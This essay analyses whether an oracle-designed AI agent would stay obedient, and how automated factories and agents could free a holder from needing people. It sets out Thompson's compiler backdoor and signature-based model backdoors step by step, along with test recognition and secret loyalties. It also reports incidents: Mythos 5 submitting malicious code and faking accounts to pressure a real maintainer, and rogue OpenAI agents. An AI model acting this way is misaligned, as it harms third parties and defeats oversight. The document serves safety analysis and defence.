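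Minerals seem less of a problem. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per unit of output over the first several doublings, but mining is only a small part of the economy, so growth would hardly slow. The same reader was more worried about gold and silver, and roughly calculated that extracting today's output of these metals from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose, though gold is hard to replace in some electronics.

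Advanced chips look like the most serious bottleneck. Another reader thought that chip production might be too complex to double every year, even with enormous spending. Binder doubted this because chips are a small share of the equipment that growth requires, but hadn't studied the question in detail and accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of the tables. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The tables count these machines by their dollar value, but a holder who can't get one can't replace it with other goods of equal value.

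The number of chips a robot needs is also very uncertain. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 performs, may be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 could control about 15 million robots if they did nothing else. But Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so the same chips could control anywhere from 150,000 to 1.5 billion robots.

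A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because the calculation assumes machines that can already do every job in a factory, and robots in 2026 are well short of that.

### What robots could do in late 2026

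Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. DeepMind tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the job while another controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

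DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made or how fast they worked. If the 96% applies to each bracket and errors are independent, only 44% of 20-bracket containers would be entirely correct, so somebody would have to check most of the robots' work. Progress on other tasks has been quick, though. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% with the previous model to 93% for closing a toolbox and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

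General language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models operated a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, and it fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time. No model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

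An oracle could write control code like this for its holder to install, but it would need people to report what the robot did. The type of control also matters. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement.

Real robots are still slow and expensive to run this way. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. That is roughly $230 an hour, compared with the $30 an hour at which Binder values a worker's time. Playground, a company that evaluates robots, calculates that if progress since September continues for a year, the best model will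 finish nine in ten of these tasks, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short period from which to predict a year, but the two forecasts differ enough that a holder's prospects could change considerably by the end of 2027.

Few humanoid robots work in factories so far. Huxiu's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments rose nearly 300% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but fewer than a fifth of the robots went to production settings and more than 60% went to research and education. Leading models score above 97% on some fixed tests but around 50% on others with less familiar scenes. Manufacturers also have no standard package of tasks that can move from one production line to another, so engineers have to adapt the robots to each new site.

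### Robots that already build robots

Industrial robots have helped build other robots for decades. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, was making about 50 robots a day this way in the early 2000s, and parts of its plant could run for up to 30 days without supervision. People still planned production, maintained the machines and dealt with faults. Other companies supplied the chips and bearings, and Nabtesco, also Japanese, supplied precision gears for the robots' joints. The plant had automated much of the assembly, but it was far from able to reproduce itself without workers or outside suppliers.

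Humanoid robots might take over some of the remaining jobs. In 2025, Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced plans for Apollo robots to help build more Apollos, beginning with simple work such as sorting and moving parts. That would reduce the human labour needed to build each robot, but people would still do the harder assembly, and other companies would still make most of the parts.

Human labour limits growth just as an imported part does. Suppose each robot takes 400 hours of human labour and the holder has 1,000 workers, who provide 2 million hours a year. They can make 5,000 robots a year, however many robots they already have. Cutting the labour to 4 hours per robot raises output to 500,000 a year, but the total still grows by the same amount each year. The holder needs more workers to grow faster until the remaining hours approach zero or robots can do that work.

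### What outsiders would notice

A small self-replicating factory would be easy to hide. Binder assumes a robot uses about one kilowatt, so 1,000 robots would draw one megawatt, which wouldn't stand out in a car plant. A million would need a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. A billion would need more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, and making them would take more still.

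Purchases might reveal the project sooner. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is about 16 times what it is in America today, and primary metals' share is 11 times as large. Outsiders could watch for unusual orders of machine tools, precision gears, steel and transformers, and use satellites to look for new foundries and power lines. A country that already exports machinery could hide the early stages by keeping more of what it makes, although its customers would notice late deliveries.

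A warning is less useful when the doubling time is shorter. Suppose outsiders discover the project when it has a million robots and take a year to respond. By then they face 2 million robots if the number doubles once a year, or about 4 billion if it doubles once a month and nothing runs short.

To judge whether closure is near, inspectors would need records of the outside parts and human working hours that went into each new group of factories. Both should fall towards zero, and the outside parts should no longer include chips, bearings or the machines that make them. Falling imports aren't enough, because a holder could be using up a stockpile. The clearest sign would be a factory that builds a second one, which then builds a third, without outside parts or human repairs. If inspectors can't get inside, they could watch what happens after a supplier stops deliveries. A holder with full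 closure could keep doubling the number of factories, while one who relies on imported chips would have to slow down when the stockpile ran out.

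## Whether an agent designed by an oracle would serve its holder

A holder whose factories run on agents needs those agents to keep obeying. If they don't, asking the oracle to design them has brought back the loss of control that restricting the oracle to advice was meant to prevent.

Suppose a hospital group asks its oracle to design an agent that defends the hospitals' network. There are four ways in which the agent could fail the people who ordered it:

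- The oracle has aims of its own and plants a flaw in the design.
- The oracle is honest, but the hospitals worded their request badly.
- The request is clear and the answer is good, but nobody knows how to give an agent safe goals.
- The agent works as intended at first and changes after deployment.

An honest oracle rules out only the planted flaw. It can help with the other three problems, but people would have to ask it the right questions and act on the answers.

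### A flaw that leaves no trace in the code

The obvious protection against a planted flaw is to read the design before building anything. In a lecture published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a programmer could get around this. The method uses a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. Unix's C compiler was itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translated the next. The attack has four steps:

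1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a second password known to the attacker.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. Translate this source once and install the binary as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler binary reinserts both changes whenever someone compiles the clean source, so the attacker can still log in as any user. The second change works because a program can contain a description of itself and copy it, much as von Neumann's machine copies its tape.

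An oracle that supplies both a training recipe and the software to run it has a similar opportunity. The hospitals' engineers could read every line of the agent's code and still miss a flaw in a tool that prepares the training data. They would be safer using tools that other people made before the oracle existed.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect a compiler that inserts malicious code absent from its source. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one. If the two are identical and the unrelated compiler doesn't insert the same malicious code, the suspect binary matches its source. People still have to read the source, which is possible for a compiler, but a trained agent has no equivalent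 source to read. Engineers could repeat its training on separate equipment and get the same parameters, but this would only confirm that the parameters came from the specified training procedure.

There is little sign so far that AI systems plant flaws in other systems they help to build. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But a superintelligent oracle might hide sabotage better, so this result is more reassuring about today's models than about the oracle.

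### Backdoors in a trained model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an answer an attacker chose when its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs. The company then sells rejected customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

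One version of the backdoor works in any such model. It relies on a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If f is the original model, the altered model g follows this rule:

g(x) = the attacker's answer if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise.

Someone who can only ask the model questions would have to forge a signature to find an input on which g and f differ. If the signature had 128 bits, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Seeing examples of the trigger wouldn't help an auditor make new ones, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training may leave the backdoor intact. An auditor who can examine the parameters has a better chance, because some part of the model must check signatures.

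Their other version is undetectable even to an auditor who has the parameters and all the training data. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data but chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. No efficient program can tell the resulting model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One proof relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

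The proofs for this stronger version cover only two simple models: one that passes its data through randomly chosen waves, and a network with a single hidden layer. Both classify inputs, whereas an agent takes long series of actions. The theorem refutes the general claim that enough inspection will find any backdoor, but it doesn't show that an oracle could hide an undetectable one in a large modern agent. The attacker also needs a way to deliver the trigger. An oracle could include it in a later answer that staff pass on to the agent, such as a list of addresses to block.

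The hospitals could generate the random numbers themselves after the oracle has committed to a recipe. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this remedy for cases where the customer specifies the method and the supplier provides only computing power. They say the problem is considerably harder when the supplier also provides the expertise, as an oracle designing an agent would. Even if the oracle couldn't choose the random numbers, it could still choose the network's structure, the data or the training code.

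More recently, Kaneko (2026) showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers are limited if they can influence training only through the labels on the examples. Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 labelled examples to teach a model a hidden rule. A defender with 5,000 labelled examples, some containing the trigger, can run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model couldn't have learned it from those labels either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the rule was simple and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. But the hospitals would need examples of the trigger, which they may not have until after an attack.

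### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An oracle might also pass on a trait without planting anything. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pick up another's preferences from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
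2. They discarded any output that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without telling it anything about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They didn't find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

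Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared in open models when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. In one setting, a student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9% when they were missing, compared with 8.9% before training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customers' training works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation holds for its models.

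This makes it unlikely that an agent trained from scratch would inherit an oracle's hidden preferences through a few lists of numbers. The risk is higher if engineers start from the oracle's own parameters, but the agent would then inherit much more than a preference for wolves. The experiment is a better argument against relying on people to read the training data, because nobody who read those lists would have found any sign of wolves. If the recipe needs artificial examples, the hospitals could get them from an unrelated model.

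### What an honest oracle removes

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to get honest answers even from an oracle that wants to escape and is clever enough to talk people into releasing it. Their "counterfactual oracle" can't earn anything by influencing its readers:

1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
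2. With a small probability, say 1%, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. In the other 99% of cases, the system gives the oracle no reward and shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy, such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by giving the figure it expects if nobody reads the answer.

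An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts has a reason to influence the outcome. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a published forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecast should forecast 10.5, because the profit will then be 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which is wrong once people have read it, but this oracle has no reason to influence the profit.

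The method suits forecasts better than designs. To reward a design that nobody reads, an automated system would have to build and test the agent without human supervision. This may be acceptable for a small agent in a simulated hospital but would be reckless for a superintelligent one. The oracle would have no motive to add a back door for later use, but it would still favour designs that score well, as would an oracle trained on how well its successors perform.

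Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can only choose from a list of answers people consider safe. With a five-bit answer, such an oracle could pick the best of 32 designs written by the hospitals' own engineers. The oracle couldn't supply a design the engineers hadn't thought of. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against getting around this limit by having several oracles each provide part of a longer answer, because the combination may be dangerous even if each part is safe.

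Bengio and colleagues try to prevent hidden aims through training. Their 2026 theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor by C × R, for one harmful event at a time. People choose the event, such as the system escaping their oversight, and limit how much the system may raise the event's odds. A predictor is dangerous if its answers would exceed that limit even after a guardrail has withheld the ones the guardrail predicts to be too harmful.

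Bengio and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that gradually harms the mental health of 100 users to illustrate why such predictors should be rare. The predictor that checks the chatbot would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of a predictor making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

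A design for an agent may need far fewer mistakes to cause harm. If the hospitals ask whether the finished design is safe and build it when the oracle approves, one wrong answer is enough, and the same assumption puts the chance of that at 1%. The theorem is meant for harms that need many coordinated errors. It excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated errors, deliberate misuse, interacting groups of predictors, and agents built on top of a predictor. Even for the predictor itself, Bengio and colleagues assume that the training data contain enough information to recognise the danger. If the theorem's assumptions held for the hospitals' oracle, the hospitals would have good grounds to believe that it wasn't plotting against them, but not that the agent it designed was safe.

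How much an honest oracle reduces the risk depends on how likely an untested one is to plant a flaw. Suppose the other three problems together give a 10% chance of losing control of the agent. If an untested oracle had a 50% chance of planting a serious flaw, replacing it with an honest one would cut the total risk from 55% to 10%. If the chance of a planted flaw were only 1%, the total would fall from 10.9% to 10%.

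### A true answer to the wrong question

An honest oracle chooses its answers because they are true, whatever people then do with them. But a question can ask for something selected for its effects. Suppose a group of hospitals asks which security agent would allow the fewest break-ins to their computer networks next year. The true answer might be an agent that disconnects every ward whenever it detects unusual traffic, which would stop doctors from seeing patients' records. The oracle could give this answer without having any goal of disconnecting wards, because the hospitals asked only for the fewest break-ins and didn't specify that doctors need access to records.

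They could add that no ward may lose its records for more than an hour a month. The best agent might then concentrate all its interruptions in intensive care, where an hour without records matters most. Each correction rules out a bad design that someone has thought of, but the search still favours whatever the wording allows.

An oracle of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose should help, because it is supposed to average over the possible meanings of a phrase, as it does over theories. Suppose the hospitals ask whether a design would "seriously disrupt care". The oracle assigns a 90% chance that they mean only a complete shutdown, and a 10% chance that they also mean long delays. The design has a 1% chance of causing disruption in the first sense and an 80% chance in the second. The oracle would therefore answer 8.9%, which is high enough to prompt someone to ask why.

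Instructions can also contain false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search offers limited reassurance, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to do such damage, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases.

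Bad wording is probably the easiest of the four problems to reduce while the oracle only gives advice. Before building anything, the hospitals can ask the oracle what the agent would do in several hundred situations, show the answers to doctors and change the request. With a genie, they might find the mistake only after the genie had carried out the command.

### Goals that nobody knows how to specify

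Some goals may be too difficult to write down, even with plenty of time to revise. Bengio and colleagues rely on people to define the harmful event that their guardrail should prevent. They say a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their own system needs only a reasonably good definition, because the predictor isn't trying to get around it. A capable agent pursuing a goal would exploit any gap between its wording and what people meant.

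The agent must also still have the correct goal after training. Suppose engineers choose designs by their scores on a safety test, and one design in 1,000 produces an agent that gets a perfect score by recognising the test. If the oracle considers 5,000 designs, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one produces such an agent, and the engineers will probably choose that design. An honest oracle could warn them if they asked how the agent would behave outside the test. It might also answer that no design it knows of is likely to be safe.

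Today's agents can act very differently from how their developers wanted, even when nobody intended harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

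AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the problem on July 28, when it noticed unusual data transfers. The activity had begun three days earlier, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action across all the models in 122 attempts at two exercises.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation to test whether the model had believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record with a summary and continues from it. The researchers edited the summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model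 continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would cause real harm.

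The models' written reasoning was also poor. Depending on the model, it mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack. Mythos 5 sometimes decided that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though any programmer who uses Claude might have one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this may be motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

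These results are particularly relevant to conversion because Mythos 5 answered questions about the attack correctly, as an oracle would, and then attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

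AISI's conditions were unusually permissive, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. This may be real progress, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement came from the model suspecting it was in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

Under a new disclosure framework, OpenAI released six cases of its agents going rogue in September, including one of an agent removing its "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but didn't discover or disclose those two until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A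 list of failures can't show how often agents fail, because it leaves out the times they behaved. But the delays suggest that the hospitals' agent could misbehave for months before anyone knew, even if its record so far was clean.

### Changes after deployment

An agent that is safe at first may become unsafe with further training. The hospitals will probably train it on new attacks, and Nief and colleagues cite 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, which found that training a language model on a narrow task could make it misbehave broadly. An update that teaches the agent to recognise a new virus could therefore also change how it treats the staff.

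Suppose the hospitals update the agent every month, and each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault. Over five years, the chance of at least one such fault is about 26%. If they test every update and catch nine faults in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 3%.

They could stop training the agent, but its memory would still change. In AISI's replays, a few words in the summary stopped most of the attacks without any change to the parameters. A false note in an agent's memory could presumably cause attacks instead. If the agent once wrongly records that a clinic's computers are decoys, it may treat them that way for years. Its surroundings also change, as staff give it new tools and attackers learn what it ignores.

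An oracle can't foresee every instruction that staff will give the agent over the next three years. However, the hospitals can keep the oracle after the agent is running and consult it before installing each update. They would lose this check if they turned the oracle itself into the agent.

### Where checking is easier than designing

Someone who needs an oracle to design an agent may still be able to check the design. Checking works best when people can say exactly what they are looking for.

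Users can sometimes remove a fault without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, as hours do on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program work out x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so the most common answer in 101 attempts is almost certainly correct. Choosing x and y doesn't help an attacker, because the program works only on random-looking numbers.

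The trick depends on a rule that connects each answer to many others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the trick to models whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. Nobody knows a comparable rule for defending a hospital. The correct response to one attack can't be worked out from the responses to 101 random attacks.

The hospitals would have to combine several kinds of check, each of which leaves something open:

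| What they want to know | How they could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software can't exceed its permissions | A proof that a computer verifies | The permissions may allow harm, or the hardware may not match the proof |
| The engineers followed the recipe | Repeat the training with the same random numbers, which the hospitals chose | The recipe itself may be harmful |
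| The agent rarely fails in ordinary use | About 3,000 varied trials without a failure, for 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 | A rare trigger may never come up |
| The agent won't harm patients to reach its goal | Realistic trials in which harming them would help | The agent may behave better because it recognises the trial |

Proofs and repeated training settle only narrow questions. Trials cover more of what the hospitals care about, but they are better at showing that an agent is unsafe than that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues accept the same limit on their proposal. Finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training error would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

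### Evidence that would justify trust

A stronger test would be to have the oracle write down, before the agent runs, how it expects the agent to act in 1,000 unfamiliar situations, including some where the agent could reach its goal faster by deceiving the staff. People who don't work for the oracle's makers would choose the situations and run the trials. If the agent did something serious that the oracle hadn't predicted in even a few trials, the hospitals would know that the oracle didn't understand its own design well enough. Accurate predictions would be good evidence against bad wording and unsafe goals, provided the oracle is honest and the agent can't tell trials from real work.

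The trials should also compare what the agent says with what it does, as AISI's did. The hospitals could ask the agent whether an action would harm patients, then test whether it takes that action midway through a ten-hour task where doing so would help. They should worry if its actions don't match its answers, even if the answers are perfect.

Trials can't rule out a cryptographic backdoor, so trust that the agent has none must come from how people made the oracle and the agent. The best evidence would be a convincing account of why the oracle's training gives it no reason to plant one, with estimates for the numbers in Bengio and colleagues' theorem. It would also help if engineers had written the training code themselves from an explanation they understood, and if a second oracle, built by different people and trained on different data, had examined the recipe. To check for later changes,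 the hospitals would need to repeat the trials after each update and regularly inspect the agent's memory.

How much evidence a holder needs that an agent will serve them depends on what the agent can do. If it can only block traffic for an hour, and staff can undo the block, a few weeks of good trials may be enough. An agent that runs a country's factories or weapons could do irreversible harm the first time it fails, so its holder would need strong evidence before switching it on. Nobody currently has a method that could provide such evidence for a superintelligent agent.

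## Whether agents free the holder from needing other people

An oracle can already give superhuman advice, such as a campaign plan, a weapon design or a budget, but its holder needs people to carry out that advice. Those people can refuse, leak the plan or delay until it fails. Perfectly obedient agents would free the holder from needing their consent.

### How people limit what advice can do

A president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office could learn from an oracle which orders to give, but would still need officials, technicians, police officers and soldiers to carry them out. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted KGB special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup had collapsed by the third day. A better plan might have avoided relying on those officers, but it would still have required somebody's help.

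Officials can also resist more quietly. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes those who leak, refuse to cooperate or deliberately work slowly as long-standing protectors of democracy. People can also stop a mistake. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats his decision as disobedience in a system that favoured protocol, and questions whether military AI would leave room for such disobedience.

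A government's need for people's help also affects how it treats them over the long term. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), states have invested in education and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government whose agents did the work and the fighting would have less reason to invest in education or extend rights, even if nobody attempted a coup.

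An oracle can weaken some of these checks without becoming an agent. Autocrats often appoint loyal but mediocre people, because capable subordinates are the most dangerous rivals. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes an argument he made with the security researcher Bruce Schneier that AI could help autocrats escape this trade-off by monitoring their subordinates or replacing them. Only replacement requires agents, because an oracle's predictions are enough for monitoring. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials being monitored, who therefore still had some power to resist.

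An oracle could also supply the skill that loyal staff lack by telling them what to do at each step. The president could then pick 500 people purely for their loyalty. However, those 500 would still be aware of what they were doing, and any of them could change their mind.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

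An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. If a president replaced officials and soldiers with such agents, nobody in the chain of command would refuse an illegal order. The president wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A developer could train agents that appear to serve the army that buys them but serve the developer instead. If those agents helped build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on. The last is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that far surpasses everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

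An oracle can create exclusive access even if its holder never uses it to design agents, which was the point of the 2012 warning about the first group to have an oracle. Loyal workforces require agents, and secret loyalty mostly does too, although a secretly loyal oracle could still slant its advice. Restricting the oracle to advice therefore holds back two of the three dangers until the holder uses it to design agents.

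Having the superintelligence design agents also reduces the number of people who could give a plot away. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes this point about AI companies, where a small group could act quickly and secretly because governments know little about the systems companies use internally.

Auditors might not find a secret loyalty even if they looked for one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first models that researchers deliberately built with one, in three sizes. Auditors who could only observe the models' behaviour did better when they knew whom a model served, but their detection rate was still low. Monitoring the training data reliably picked out the examples that taught the loyalty. This is a good defence for an army that trains its own agents, but much less useful to one that buys them, because a dishonest supplier could hand over clean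 data that it never trained on.

### Safeguards that put the check into the agents

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose setting rules against using AI for coups, auditing AI for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most advanced capabilities so that no single group can surprise the rest. They also want agents in governments and armies to follow the law instead of any one official.

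*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops that last idea. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe used the term "AI henchmen" for perfectly loyal agents that will break the law for whoever they serve. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before governments give agents government power, they should verify that the agents obey the law even when told to break it.

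Such agents could be a stronger check than people are. Suppose the president orders 100 police units to clear protesters from the capital and needs at least 60 to obey. If each commander independently has a 70% chance of obeying, the order succeeds about 99% of the time. Copies of one agent in charge of 100 robotic units would probably all make the same choice, so a 70% chance of obedience gives the president only a 70% chance of success. But if the chance of obedience is 50%, the president has about a 3% chance of success with the human commanders and a 50% chance with the agents. Real commanders watch what others do before deciding, so their choices are not fully independent and they behave somewhat more like the agents.

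With agents, most of the check on the holder's power depends on whoever controls their training. A legislature that buys agents for the police can require them to follow the law. But a president who privately asks an oracle for agents can leave that requirement out, and a president who controls the legislature can change the law.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would have to check compliance with both rules. The first rule would end exclusive access to an oracle, but it would also let many more people ask it for an agent. A country that worries about a single powerful holder might reasonably want the opposite access rule from one that worries about people recklessly using an oracle to make agents.

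### Three holders compared

The table shows whose cooperation the president would still need, depending on what the oracle's answers have produced. The last column assumes robots that can do most manual work and factories that can make most of their own parts, neither of which exists yet.

| Task | Advice only | Software agents | Agents and automated factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Scientists, programmers and laboratory staff | Laboratory staff for physical experiments, and technicians who keep the computers running | Suppliers of anything the factories can't make |
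| Cyber operations | Operators who enter the commands and can see the target | Computer technicians, and perhaps an insider if the target is offline | Chip suppliers, and perhaps the same insider |
| Administration | Officials at every level | Police, inspectors and other field staff, and a public that mostly complies | A public that mostly complies, unless the president rules by force alone |
| Physical force | Soldiers, mechanics and arms makers | Nearly all the same people, except planners and some drone pilots | Suppliers of chips and raw materials, and engineers for faults that robots can't repair |

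Software agents make the biggest difference to cyber operations. With advice alone, the president needs a team to break into the election commission's computers, and everyone on the team can see whose computers they are. With agents, one person could start the operation. Research done on computers changes almost as much, but a new drug or explosive still requires laboratory work.

In administration, agents can replace people at desks much sooner than people in the field. Agents might assess ten million tax returns, but if someone refuses to pay, an officer still has to go and seize their property. Some governments are already moving toward administration by agents. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

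Agents without bodies are least able to replace people in the use of physical force. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, points out that most American military equipment is operated by people, physically secured and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. A swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's "AI-enabled" drones still have pilots and need crews to launch them.

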